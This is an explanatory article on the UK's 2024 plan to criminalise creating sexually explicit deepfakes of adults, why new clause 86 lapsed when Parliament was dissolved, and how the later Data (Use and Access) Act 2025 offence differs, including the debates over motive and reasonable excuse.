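# The UK's 2024 plan to criminalise making sexual deepfakes: its lapse and revival

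## What was announced in April 2024 and why it never became law

On 16 April 2024, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced that it would criminalise creating a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without that person's consent in England and Wales. Sharing such an image was already an offence, but the new offence would apply even if nobody else ever saw the image. Ministers added it to the Criminal Justice Bill, a wide-ranging bill already before Parliament, and the House of Commons agreed to it on 15 May. A week later, Sunak called a general election. The bill had not completed its passage through Parliament, so it lapsed, along with the deepfake offence. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 later legislated for a broader offence, which has been in force since 6 February 2026. Participants disagreed throughout about whether the criminal law should cover an image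 that its maker never shares, and whether prosecutors should have to prove the maker's motive.

### Deepfakes and the law before April 2024

A sexually explicit deepfake is a fabricated or altered image or video that appears to show a real person nude or in a sexual act. The best-known method, described in the BBC's *Creating sexually explicit deepfakes to become a criminal offence*, uses artificial intelligence to replace one person's face with another's, most often putting a famous woman's face into a pornographic film. Early face-swapping took some skill and a good supply of pictures. With a nudification tool, an app or website that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, the user only has to upload a clothed picture and the software fills in an invented body. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Tackling the regulation of sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) notes that a complete stranger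 could now make such images with only a computer program. It also cites fakes of the singer Taylor Swift that spread on the social network X in January 2024, one of which drew 47 million views. A year later a minister told the Commons that the technology to make realistic sexual deepfakes of anyone was "readily available", according to *Intimate Image Abuse and Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2025) in Hansard, Parliament's official record of debates.

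The Online Safety Act 2023 had already made it a crime to share these images. It added section 66B to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the main statute on sexual crime in England and Wales, with effect from the end of January 2024. Kingsley Napley explain that section 66B covers sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate photograph or film that shows or "appears to show" a person. The definition of a photograph or film includes an image made or altered by computer graphics, so the section covers deepfakes. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison, or up to two years if the sharer meant to cause distress or wanted sexual gratification.

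A person who made a deepfake of an adult and kept it had not committed the sharing offence, and there was no separate offence of making it. This gap applied only to images of adults. Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 already made it a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a deepfake, and section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 made it a crime to possess one.

### The amendment of January 2024

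The Criminal Justice Bill gave the opposition a chance to close the gap in the law. The Commons had approved the bill in principle in November 2023 and sent it to a public bill committee, a small group of MPs who go through a bill clause by clause and can propose changes. The government had already included new offences of taking intimate photographs without consent and installing hidden cameras to do so. On 11 January 2024 Alex Norris, a Labour shadow minister, asked the committee to go further.

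Norris's amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2024), a republished transcript, would have made it an offence to use computer graphics or any other digital technology to create an image that appears to show another person in an intimate state. The prosecution would have had to prove that the defendant acted for sexual gratification, to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to commit one of the existing image offences. A defendant could have avoided conviction by proving a reasonable excuse or the subject's consent. The maximum sentence would have been two years in prison. Norris cited Dame Vera Baird, a former Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, who had told the committee in December that this use of deepfakes "needs making unlawful".

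Jess Phillips, a Labour MP on the committee, said she knew of faked sexual images of herself on pornographic websites, and of others showing her colleague Angela Rayner. The first she saw, about eight years earlier, were crudely made with photo-editing software, and she laughed at them. She now feared that such pictures would become very realistic, and said that even somebody in her position could do nothing about it.

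Laura Farris, the justice minister answering for the government, rejected the amendment. She relied chiefly on the Law Commission, the independent body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, which had concluded that an offence of making sexual deepfakes was unnecessary. Farris repeated its worry about "overcriminalisation" and its doubts that prosecutors could prove an intent to cause distress when the maker had not shared the image. In her view, most of the harmful conduct involved sharing or threats, and the Online Safety Act dealt with both. She conceded that the relevant provisions were not yet in force and pointed to a review of pornography that the government had launched the same day.

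She had also asked her officials what would happen if a schoolboy made a deepfake of another pupil and never shared it, and they told her that the 1978 and 1988 Acts covered the case. According to Parallel Parliament, Phillips replied with the example of a pupil in the same classroom who was about to turn 18. The law would treat a deepfake of that pupil as a problem one day and not the next, Phillips said, "as though the abuse of adult women is just fine".

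That was the weak point in the minister's answer. Her officials had shown that Parliament was willing to punish making an unshared image when its subject was a child, and the objection about proving intent did not arise there. Norris said he had little concern about overcriminalisation and that the Law Commission's report "was not carved on tablets of stone". But he did not press the amendment to a vote, saying that Labour would wait to see how the existing laws worked and would return to the point if they failed.

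### The announcement and new clause 86

The government changed its mind within about three months. Some of the pressure came from outside Parliament. *Glamour*, a women's magazine, had collected victims' accounts and surveyed its readers, 91% of whom said that deepfake technology threatened the safety of women. The survey measured readers' opinions, not how common the abuse was, but the ministry cited it in its announcement. The announcement also quoted Deborah Joseph, *Glamour*'s European editorial director, who called the plan "an important first step", and Cally Jane Beech, a former *Love Island* contestant who had been a victim of deepfakes earlier that year. Norris claimed some credit on his website, noting that the government had first rejected his amendment and then confirmed that it would table its own.

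The Ministry of Justice announced the plan in a press release, *Government cracks down on ‘deepfakes’ creation* (2024). Anyone who made a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, in order to cause alarm, humiliation or distress, would commit an offence even if they did not intend to share it. Those convicted would face a criminal record and an unlimited fine. Farris, who had rejected an offence of creating such images in January, now called making them "despicable and completely unacceptable irrespective of whether the image is shared". The ministry did not explain how her earlier objections had been resolved.

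The ministry also warned that offenders who went on to share an image could go to jail, but the existing sharing offence already allowed for that. The change was that the same person could be charged with both making and sharing an image, which might lengthen the sentence. The maximum penalty for making alone was a fine, whereas Norris had proposed up to two years in prison. Farris had told the committee in January that, elsewhere in the bill, taking a real intimate photograph without consent would carry up to six months in prison, whatever the reason for taking it. The government's scheme therefore set a higher maximum penalty for secretly photographing a colleague undressing than for faking a picture of the same scene.

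The Labour opposition supported the principle. Yvette Cooper, then shadow home secretary, called making such images a "gross violation" of a person's autonomy and privacy, the BBC reported. But Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, objected to the requirement to prove intent to cause distress. The broadcaster Cathy Newman, who had found her own face in a deepfake video, thought a law covering one jurisdiction might have no effect on the video's maker, because nobody had found them.

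On 15 May Farris moved the promised offence in the Commons as new clause 86 to the bill. The official list of outcomes, UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Report Stage Decisions)* (2024), marks it "Agreed to". The clause would have inserted a section 66AD into the Sexual Offences Act 2003, requiring the prosecution to prove one of two motives. The offence was to be summary-only, meaning only a magistrates' court could try it, and the only penalty was a fine.

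### How the bill fell

The Commons had agreed to add new clause 86 to a bill, but the bill still had several stages to pass before it could become law. The vote came at report stage, when the whole House considers changes to the version that the committee has produced. The bill then needed a third reading, which is a final Commons vote on the bill as it stands at that point, before going through the same series of stages in the House of Lords. If the Lords changed it, the bill would go back and forth until both Houses accepted the same text. It would then become an Act once it received royal assent, the monarch's formal approval.

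The bill had not finished report stage. The government had split the stage over two days, the first of which was 15 May. On 16 May Penny Mordaunt, the minister in charge of Commons business, provisionally set the second for Tuesday 4 June. In Parallel Parliament's *Business of the House Debate* (2024), her Labour opposite number, Lucy Powell, complains that the bill had left committee in January, that MPs had faced more than 180 pages of amendments on the first day, and that the government had published 22 changes of its own very late the night before. She wanted the second day to be "next week, not in another three". The following week's timetable instead included general debates on Ukraine and on potholes, and a motion on pub opening hours during the European football championship. Powell suspected that ministers feared defeat on parts of the bill. This was an opponent's guess, though the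 bill did contain contentious proposals.

Much of the debate was left for 4 June, with 130 pages of amendments outstanding according to the BBC's *Which laws were passed in final days of Parliament?*. The heading of the amendment paper for 22 May, UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill, As Amended (Amendment Paper)* (2024), lists subjects including police powers, the management of offenders, begging, rough sleeping, anti-social behaviour, public order, retail crime and conversion practices. The government's proposals for 4 June included a legal duty on adults working with children to report suspected child sex offences.

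On 22 May, the date on that amendment paper, Sunak called a general election for 4 July. Parliament must be dissolved for an election, and most bills that have not become law by then lapse. A new government that wants the measure must introduce it again and take it through every stage. There are narrow exceptions. A bill to build a Holocaust memorial in Westminster could carry over because it was a hybrid bill, a type that affects particular private interests and follows different rules. The Criminal Justice Bill could not, because it was an ordinary government bill.

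The wash-up is the short period between the calling of an election and the closing of Parliament, when the government can try to rush outstanding bills through. It needs the opposition's agreement, because there is no time to overcome resistance. In 2024 the wash-up lasted two days, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Parliament prorogued, formally ending its session, on Friday 24 May, and dissolution followed on 30 May. Bills close to completion had the best chance of passing. The Victims and Prisoners Bill, which set up compensation for victims of the infected blood scandal, had reached its last stages in the Lords and passed. The Criminal Justice Bill had not yet entered the Lords.

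The second day of report stage never took place. Mordaunt announced the business for the final two days on the morning of 23 May, and a government whip read out a fuller list later that day. The fuller list, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Business of the House* (2024), does not include the Criminal Justice Bill. UK Parliament's (2024) catalogue of the bill's papers contains no proceedings after 15 May, only notices of amendments, which officials went on publishing until 24 May. The catalogue does not class the bill as withdrawn or defeated. The bill ran out of time, and the Welsh Government later included it among those that fell at dissolution.

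On 23 May, a Conservative MP asked Mordaunt to rescue two of the bill's measures, on dangerous cycling and on "cuckooing", in which criminals take over a vulnerable person's home. He argued that both had gone into the bill without opposition, and asked whether they could get through the wash-up "just as they are". Mordaunt promised to pass his words on to the negotiators, but nothing came of it. The MP could have made the same argument for new clause 86, the deepfake offence, but the exchange in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2024) does not mention it. Powell, listing the commitments that the election had left "up in the air or in the bin", named the smoking ban, the football regulator and the promises to renters, but not deepfakes. Earlier that day, an opposition MP responding to a statement on artificial intelligence had asked that any future regulation specifically mention harms to women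 and girls, particularly from deepfakes. The minister's reply was about climate modelling, copyright and international summits.

No attempt to save the clause has come to light, though someone may have raised it in the parties' private negotiations over the wash-up. The government could have offered to cut the bill down to the parts that everyone accepted, but even the shortened bill would have needed to pass its remaining Commons stages and all of its Lords stages in two days.

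### What remained lawful

The law of England and Wales therefore did not change. It was still not an offence for an adult to make a sexual image by putting an adult colleague's holiday photograph through a nudification tool and keep the result, whether out of spite or for sexual pleasure. Sending the image to someone, or threatening to, was a crime under section 66B. Making the image was also a crime if the person shown was under 18. The harassment and communications offences that Farris had mentioned in January might apply to someone who used a fake to torment its subject, but they require some conduct beyond making the image.

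The bill's other image offences also lapsed, including taking intimate photographs without consent and installing hidden cameras. The older and narrower laws on voyeurism and "upskirting", which the bill would have replaced, stayed in force. In late June, days before the election, Kingsley Napley said it remained to be seen whether the next government would revive the deepfake offence.

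## Whether making an image should be a crime if it is never shared

When ministers announced the creation offence in April 2024, they went against the advice of the Law Commission. The Ministry of Justice had asked the Commission in 2019 to review the criminal law on taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent. The Commission consulted the public for three months in 2021, received 354 written responses and published its final report on 7 July 2022. It recommended widening the law considerably, but advised against an offence of making an intimate image without consent.

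### The Law Commission's case

Under the scheme summarised in the Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse*, the basic offence would be intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image without the subject's consent and without reasonably believing that they consented, whatever the defendant's motive. More serious offences would cover people who acted for sexual gratification or to cause distress, and people who threatened to share an image. According to the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, the sharing and threat offences would apply whether the image was "original, altered or created in any way", so they would cover deepfakes and nudified photographs. But the Commission recommended that it should not be a crime "simply to 'make' an intimate image" without consent. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a law article that quotes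 this passage, calls the recommendation "categorically incorrect".

Colette Allen, another critic, set out the Commission's reasons that same month on Inforrm, a media law blog. The Commission called making a deepfake a "violation of the subject's sexual autonomy", but did not think the harm serious enough for the criminal law, because in its view the real damage came when somebody shared the image. It thought a woman who did not know the image existed would suffer little or no harm from it.

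The same could be said of a woman who never discovers that a hidden camera has filmed her, yet the Commission wanted to punish such filming. It distinguished the two by arguing that taking a real image invades privacy more tangibly, and violates the subject's autonomy whether or not she knows. The distinction has some force, because a camera in a changing room captures how a particular woman looks undressed, which she had kept to herself. A deepfake shows somebody else's body or an imaginary one, so the maker learns nothing about the woman beyond what her clothed photograph showed.

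The Commission then considered freedom of expression, which its terms of reference required it to respect under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 allows governments to restrict this freedom in proportion to a legitimate aim. Because the Commission had found little harm in making an image without sharing it, it concluded that a ban would be disproportionate. That conclusion depends on its assessment of harm, so anyone who thinks the harm is greater will also judge proportionality differently.

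Enforcement was also a difficulty, which the Commission explained when it rejected a related offence of possessing intimate images without the subject's consent. *Law Commission's report, on possession of intimate images*, a post by punter99 (2022) on an online forum for people with criminal records, quotes the passage. The Commission found the question "very finely balanced" but feared overcriminalisation, and thought that policing possession would take "vast resources". In practice, officers might only tell someone to delete an image, with no way to check every device and cloud account. Much of this also applies to making, since a person who makes a deepfake and keeps it also possesses it. The numbers were already large, with one website that digitally stripped photographs of women receiving 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021, according to the Law Commission.

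### The subject who does not know

Allen accused the Commission of inconsistency. Elsewhere in the report, it had recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove actual harm, because harm of this kind is subjective, rarely physical and hard to define, and requiring proof of it would obstruct prosecutions. Allen inferred that the Commission must consider the act itself wrong, so it could not excuse making a deepfake on the grounds that it caused no harm.

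Parliament can forbid a type of conduct because it is usually harmful, without making prosecutors prove harm in each case. Speed limits work this way. The Commission could therefore consistently hold that sharing a deepfake is usually harmful enough to forbid and that making one is not.

Allen's argument about knowledge is harder to answer. The Commission accepted that making a deepfake violates its subject's autonomy, and that taking a secret photograph does so even if the subject never learns of it. Her ignorance therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, which leaves only the photograph's more tangible invasion of privacy. Allen disputed that distinction too, arguing that making a deepfake breaches a woman's right to choose who sees her as a sexual being, whether or not she finds out.

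Clare McGlynn, the Durham law professor who had criticised the April announcement, and her co-author Toparlak argued in *The 'new voyeurism'* (2025) that lawmakers should treat making sexual deepfakes as a new form of voyeurism. The existing voyeurism offence covers recording another person's private act without consent for sexual gratification, even if the victim does not know about the recording and the offender never shows it to anyone.

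This reply answers the Commission on its own terms, and it succeeds on the question of knowledge. It is weaker on privacy, because a voyeur sees something real. Better technology may produce fakes that fool other people, but it does not remove this difference when an image stays private, because the man who made it knows that it is false. The disagreement is about whether sexual privacy protects only the facts about a person's body, or also some control over how others depict it. In a philosophical paper on deepfake pornography and consent, Claire Benn observed that, despite the public outcry, there had been little sustained attempt to explain why creating such images is objectionable from the subject's point of view.

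In practice, few prosecutions would involve a subject who never finds out. Police can act only once somebody has discovered the image, and that will often be the subject or someone who tells her. She then knows that a colleague or former partner made it, and has to wonder whether he has sent it to anyone. The Commission's premise that the subject is unaware of the image does not fit her case well. However, a police investigation could cause that harm by revealing the image to her. Officers who searched a man's phone for some other reason and found fakes of a dozen women might have to approach each of them to establish that she had not consented.

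Allen also pointed out that a file can leak, through hacking or otherwise, and that its maker is responsible for the risk. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses the same point against the claim that a deepfake is merely a sexual fantasy, because nobody can steal or accidentally forward a thought. This reply concedes more to the Commission than any of the others, since it accepts that sharing causes most of the harm and treats making as the step that creates the danger. But neither Allen nor the later article gives any figure for how often private deepfakes leak, and the argument would equally justify punishing possession.

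There is little evidence of harm from images that nobody has shared. Federica Fedorczyk, in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, argues that both making and sharing satisfy the harm principle, the doctrine that the state may punish conduct only if it harms others. She cites a survey in which 93% of revenge porn victims reported severe emotional harm and 51% had considered suicide. Those victims' images had been shared, and Fedorczyk acknowledges that the studies she relies on do not focus on deepfakes. She also cites a Harvard master's thesis in which victims of image-based abuse, including sexual deepfakes, described "irreparable harm". *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also supports its claims about creation with research on adolescents whose images others had spread. Discovering an unshared fake plausibly causes serious distress, but these sources do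 not measure how much.

### Harm beyond the person in the picture

McGlynn wrote after the April announcement that her main justification for a creation offence had always been "ending the easy access and normalisation of deepfake sexual abuse". She and Toparlak described an "invisible threat" that now pervades the lives of all women and girls. Any woman with pictures online is a possible target, and she may post less or withdraw from public life as a result.

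The Commission had weighed the harm to the person in the image, while McGlynn's argument included women who might never appear in one. Her argument therefore does not refute the Commission's premise about the unaware subject. It is relevant to freedom of expression, though, because women who fall silent lose some of theirs. Allen had already complained in 2022 that the Commission gave this too little attention, citing research by Jonathon Penney which found that online abuse inhibited women's speech more than men's.

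However, that research dealt with abuse women had encountered and images others had shared. A woman who fears being deepfaked presumably fears most that other people will see the images, and sharing them was already a crime. Making creation an offence would relieve that fear only if it made the images, or the tools for making them, noticeably scarcer.

Some scholars reject the whole approach. *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws*, a criminologist's article that the Canadian privacy association FIPA republished, objects to conflating deepfake pornography with misogyny and sexual harm. It also warns that new criminal laws can restrict sexual fantasy and promote the prison system.

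In Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill Debate*, Farris gave the Commons a further reason on 15 May, calling the making of these images "a gateway to more serious offending". If she meant sharing, the claim is true but tells us little, since somebody has to make a deepfake before anyone can share it. If she meant that men who make images in private progress to worse crimes, she needed evidence, and she offered the House no figures. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also warns that offenders' behaviour may escalate, possibly to physical assaults, but presents this as a risk and not as a finding.

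### Teenage boys and the fear of overcriminalisation

Farris acknowledged that the government had "diverged" from the Commission and tried to answer its worry about criminalising too many people. She accepted that the new offence could catch young people, "particularly teenage boys". For that reason, she said, making an image would not by itself lead to a prison sentence or put the offender on the sex offenders register. Neither protection would apply if he shared the image.

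These limits reduced the punishment but not the number of people who could be convicted. A 16-year-old boy who made a fake nude of his teacher would avoid prison and the register, but he could still get a criminal record for an offence under the Sexual Offences Act. The limits also didn't help a boy whose deepfake showed a classmate under 18, because the laws on indecent images of children already applied to him and allow imprisonment.

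The Commission had already chosen to rely on discretion rather than exempt teenagers from its own sharing offences. It reasoned that the youth justice system exists to handle such cases and that prosecutors should bring them only when the public interest requires it. Supporters of a creation offence could say the same about making images, although there would be more potential suspects. Parliament did not keep Farris's compromise when it returned to the subject. According to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, attempts to remove the possibility of custody from the later offences failed.

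### Whether the announcement deterred anyone

Supporters of new clause 86 claimed that it was already working before MPs had voted on it. Farris told the House that within days of the announcement two major deepfake or nudification sites had blocked UK users, anticipating that even using them would become a crime. The technology magazine *Wired* had also reported that the biggest deepfake pornography site was blocked in the UK. Vicky Ford, a Conservative MP, said that Apple and Google had since removed some nudification apps from their stores, but she introduced this with "I am told" and named neither the apps nor her source.

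The website blocks are the better evidence, because the sites' operators singled out British visitors when Britain proposed to change its law. The blocks suggest that a creation offence can influence the businesses that supply the tools, even if the police rarely catch individual makers. McGlynn wanted this kind of effect. She also expected the law to help regulators demand more from internet platforms, although she thought the need to prove a motive would weaken it.

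But Farris spoke only a month after the announcement, too early to know whether the blocks would last, and the proposed offence that had prompted them lapsed the following week. Visitors can also easily evade a location-based block by using a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Other services remained available. *Understanding deepfaking*, a later page by the British Christian campaign group CARE, cites a nudification site with about 2.8 million unique visitors a month, 1.1 million of whom came through links on other websites. Google searches for phrases such as "AI clothes remover" still returned such tools near the top of the results. It is unclear from the visitor total how many were British, but the total gives no reason to think that the 2024 withdrawals made the tools hard to find.

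### Whether Britain was first

Farris also told MPs that theirs was "the first national legislature to take this step", or, if she was wrong, "among the first". She was right to hedge, because the Dutch criminal code already punished making a sexual image of a person without consent, and in November 2023 a Dutch court applied it to a man who had made and distributed a deepfake video. The states of Victoria, in Australia, and Texas had also passed laws, in 2022 and 2023 respectively, while the clause Farris was moving never took effect.

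Other governments have since acted. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, shows that the maximum prison terms for making a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult varied widely in August 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Maximum prison term for making |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 years |
| Florida | 5 years |
| Victoria | 3 years |
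| New South Wales | 3 years |
| South Australia | 2 years |
| Netherlands | 1 year |
| Texas | 1 year |

New clause 86 would have been milder than any of these because its penalty was a fine. South Korea also imposes up to three years in prison for possessing, buying, saving or watching such images, which goes well beyond what the Law Commission recommended.

Many lawmakers still take the same approach as the Commission and do not criminalise making an image that is never shared. Federal law in the United States covers publishing sexual deepfakes and threatening to publish them, and the offences in Canada and the Republic of Ireland also cover only distribution and threats. Australia's federal offence requires transmission, and the maximum sentence is longer if the sender also made the image. A European Union directive requires member states to criminalise sharing by June 2027 but lets them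 decide whether to criminalise creation. Fedorczyk urges them to go further than the directive requires.

Farris told MPs that justice ministers from the other G7 countries were watching Britain closely, but two of those countries, the United States and Canada, later passed national laws that cover only sharing and threats. Proposals closer to her clause have come from within the United Kingdom. According to Bailie, the Scottish government has consulted on making it an offence to create intimate images or ask someone else to create them, and Northern Ireland's justice minister plans to add similar offences to a bill already before the Assembly.

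## Whether prosecutors should have to prove a motive

Under new clause 86, prosecutors would have had to prove both that a man had made a sexually explicit deepfake of a woman without her consent and why he had made it. Conservative ministers proposed this motive requirement in 2024. Labour ministers revived it in January 2025 but later gave way to peers and campaigners who wanted the offence to depend on consent alone.

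### The two offences in new clause 86

The clause, printed in full in UK Parliament's list of decisions for 15 May 2024, contained two offences. The first was intentionally creating a "purported sexual image" of someone without their consent, with the aim of causing them alarm, distress or humiliation. The second was creating such an image for the sexual gratification of the maker or someone else. The April press release had mentioned only the intent to cause distress. Adding sexual gratification widened the plan considerably, because a man who makes fakes for his own pleasure may well hope that the woman never finds out.

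Both offences required proof that the subject had not consented, but only the sexual gratification offence also required proof that the maker did not reasonably believe she had. The drafters presumably saw little need for that requirement in the distress offence, since someone who sets out to humiliate a woman with a picture will rarely think she has agreed to it.

A purported sexual image had to look like a photograph or film of an adult, so a drawing or painting would not have counted. The person had to be engaged in sexual activity of a kind not ordinarily done in public, or have exposed genitals, anus or breasts, though bare breasts did not count in settings where people ordinarily see them. A fake of a colleague posing in her underwear would usually have fallen outside the definition, as would a retouched version of a real nude photograph if the editing showed nothing sexual that was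 not already there.

The clause did not create an offence of asking someone else to make an image, and it contained no defence of reasonable excuse.

### The case for a narrow offence

Farris defended the motive requirement mainly by arguing that the offence was new. According to Parallel Parliament, she asked MPs to accept "an iterative approach for the time being" and reminded them that the Law Commission had advised against legislating at all. A government unsure how a new crime will work can start with the clearest cases and widen the law later.

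A motive requirement also limits overcriminalisation by excluding some people from the offence. But it was a poor way to protect the teenage boys Farris had in mind, because a boy who made a fake nude out of sexual interest would have been guilty, while a 40-year-old who made one to win a bet might not have been.

She could fairly say that Labour's own amendment in January had also required proof of a motive. When the Conservative MP Maria Miller asked Labour's Alex Cunningham why he was not pressing for an offence based on consent, he said she had made a strong point and that it was for the government to respond.

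Another argument for requiring proof of motive was that an offence based on consent might lead courts to examine a woman's sexual history. Lord Parkinson, then a Conservative minister, had made this argument in an earlier debate on cyberflashing, the sending of unwanted pictures of genitals. McGlynn replied in a November 2024 briefing that the same objection would apply to the sharing offence, which the government had already based on consent. She thought the remedy was to improve investigations rather than draft the law to allow for their failings. New clause 86 would not have avoided the risk anyway, because both of its offences required the prosecution to prove that the subject had not consented. A defendant could therefore have disputed consent as well as motive.

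### The case against proving motive

Campaigners objected on the day of the April announcement. In the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government criminalises creation of deepfakes but with a major loophole* (2024), its director, Andrea Simon, predicted that technology platforms would claim their sites were for "humour" and that perpetrators would have a ready defence. The coalition pointed out that Parliament had recently removed the need to prove intent from the basic sharing offence because intent was so difficult to establish. The plan then mentioned only distress. The later addition of sexual gratification as a motive met part of Simon's objection, but it did not deal with people who said they were joking.

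Miller, who had campaigned on intimate image abuse for nearly a decade, told the Commons that people also make these images for money, for fun, for their friends or to add to a collection (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Maria Miller contributions to the Criminal Justice Bill 2023-24*). She argued that most sexual offences do not require a motive and that the wrong lay in creating the image without consent.

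Some of her examples were weaker than others. New clause 86 covered the gratification of "another person", so someone who sold fakes to customers for their sexual pleasure could have been guilty under it. He might have answered that he only wanted to earn money and did not care what customers did with the pictures, but a court would not have had to believe him. A collector of fake nudes would also have struggled to deny a sexual purpose. The clearest gap in the clause was for people who made images for fun.

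The prosecution would have had to prove one of the two motives beyond reasonable doubt, so a plausible alternative explanation might have been enough for an acquittal. Miller feared that a "good lawyer" could prove that a defendant had not meant to cause distress, but the defence would not have had to prove anything.

But courts regularly infer intent from conduct, and a folder of fake nudes on a man's phone is fairly strong evidence of a sexual purpose. McGlynn therefore focused on the police, arguing that experience with the sharing offence showed that having to prove a motive "puts the police off investigating cases". Even if prosecutors found sexual gratification easy to prove, which she said was disputed, many reports would never reach them. This objection is more convincing than the claim that every defendant could talk his way out of a conviction, though her briefing gives no figures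 for the investigations lost. It had some support on the government side. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13*, a Conservative member of the bill committee, discussing the existing laws on taking intimate images, acknowledges that "one of the issues was proving intent".

On 15 May Miller asked Farris why the clause did not treat consent as pivotal, as the Online Safety Act had done. Farris replied that it did, and cited the two subsections that required the person depicted not to have consented. This did not answer the objection, because prosecutors would also have had to prove motive, which Farris listed as a further requirement moments later. If two men had each made the same fake of the same woman without her consent, one to upset her and the other to amuse himself, only the first would have committed an offence.

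Miller returned to the point at the end of the debate and said the chair of the Justice Committee agreed with her that removing the intent requirement would be consistent with the law on sexual offences. Farris promised to consider it, but the bill fell before she made any change.

### How Labour came to drop the requirement

The argument resumed in the House of Lords on 13 December 2024, when peers debated a private member's bill from the Conservative Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge. Her proposed offences depended on consent. In Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), she asked Lord Ponsonby, the Labour justice minister, to promise that the government's own creation offence would not require proof of intent. He answered that victims never have to prove a perpetrator's intent, because the police and the Crown Prosecution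 Service do that. He was right about victims, and some campaigners did blur that point, but Owen had asked whether anyone would have to prove intent.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said the debate had been meant to secure "strict liability", an offence that does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. A consent-based offence does not fit that description, because prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to create the image and did not reasonably believe that the subject consented. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, told Ponsonby that a law requiring proof of intent would be "worse than useless". Ponsonby said only that the government was actively considering the matter.

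The following month ministers proposed a motive requirement after all. Their amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill reproduced new clause 86 almost word for word, including the fine-only penalty. The main addition let courts take the images, and the devices holding them, from offenders.

Ponsonby did not explain in December why prosecutors might need to prove a motive, and he did not defend the requirement when he introduced the amendment in January. Labour had supported new clause 86 in opposition, so ministers probably found it convenient to reuse text that government lawyers had already drafted. They may also have wanted to limit the number of prosecutions. Ponsonby had stressed that any new offence must fit the existing law and be practical to prosecute, and he later acknowledged concerns about bringing children into the criminal justice system unnecessarily.

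The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government U-turn on deepfakes offence* (2025) dates the government's reported change of mind to 26 January, only days after the amendment appeared. On 28 January Ponsonby moved the amendment but said he would withdraw it and bring forward a consent-based offence with "no additional intent element". He told peers that ministers had listened to them and considered additional evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025), but he did not describe that evidence. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, read out part of a briefing by McGlynn and said it had significantly affected people who read it.

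Ministers also had a practical reason to give way. Owen had tabled a consent-based amendment with support from Labour, Liberal Democrat and independent peers, and she was prepared to force a vote unless Ponsonby gave her the assurances she wanted. The Conservative front bench also backed her.

Lord Pannick, an independent peer and barrister, argued that if the requirement to prove a motive returned, defendants would offer "all sorts of spurious explanations". He asked Ponsonby, the minister, to confirm that the new offence would require neither an intent to cause distress nor a purpose of sexual gratification, and Ponsonby nodded.

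### The dispute over reasonable excuse

Without a motive requirement, the offence might criminalise people who had a good reason for making an image. Ponsonby proposed to protect them with a defence of reasonable excuse. Pannick could not think of anyone who would have a reasonable excuse for making a fake sexual image without reasonably believing that the subject consented, and he asked Ponsonby for an example.

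At the bill's third reading in February, the minister argued that ministers "simply cannot know all the circumstances now and in the future" and that the defence was necessary to keep the offence proportionate, Northern Times reports. The government did not rely on a particular example. A police expert might recreate a fake to show a court how a defendant made it, or a researcher might test whether a nudification tool blocks pictures of politicians. Such cases would be rare, and the researcher could often use volunteers instead, but it would be hard to justify convicting the police expert.

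Browne said on 28 January that the accused should have to demonstrate a reasonable excuse. By third reading he had joined Owen, Pannick and Clement-Jones in proposing to delete the defence, as UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* shows. In a later debate, a peer asked the minister to assure the House that no court would accept "artistic purposes" as an excuse. In May 2025 Baroness Cash, a Conservative peer and member of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said she had some sympathy with the view that freedom of expression under Article 10 required a defence, but was concerned about how broad this one was, Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) records.

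The defence remained, but Owen secured a safeguard requiring ministers to review how the defence works and report to Parliament within two years of the offences coming into force, that is, by early February 2028. According to Westminster Brief, the government supported her amendments.

Motive can still matter at trial, because a defendant can argue that he was joking. But this defence is much less useful to him than the old requirement would have been. Under new clause 86, the prosecution would have had to prove that he wanted to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification. Now he must prove that he was joking and persuade the court that this is a reasonable excuse for making a sexual image of someone without her consent. The statute does not define a reasonable excuse, so the courts will have to decide what counts as one.

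### New clause 86 and section 138 compared

Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added four sections to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 66E makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. Section 66F makes requesting one a separate offence. Section 66G defines terms, and section 66H sets the time limit for charges.

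The new offences cover more images than new clause 86 because they use the definition of an "intimate state" in section 66D, which already applied to the sharing offence. The definition includes sexual acts, using the toilet, and genitals, buttocks or breasts that are exposed or covered only by underwear or transparent clothing. An image still meets the definition if an emoji hides the relevant part of the body. As under new clause 86, the image must look like a photograph or film, and retouching a real intimate photograph is not an offence if the result reveals nothing new.

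| | New clause 86 | Section 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification | None required |
| Images covered | Sexual activity, or exposed genitals, anus or breasts | Anything showing an "intimate state", including underwear and toilet images |
| Requests to others | No separate offence | An offence, even if nobody makes the image |
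| Excuse | No specific defence | Defendant must prove a reasonable excuse |
| Maximum penalty | A fine | Six months in prison, a fine or both |
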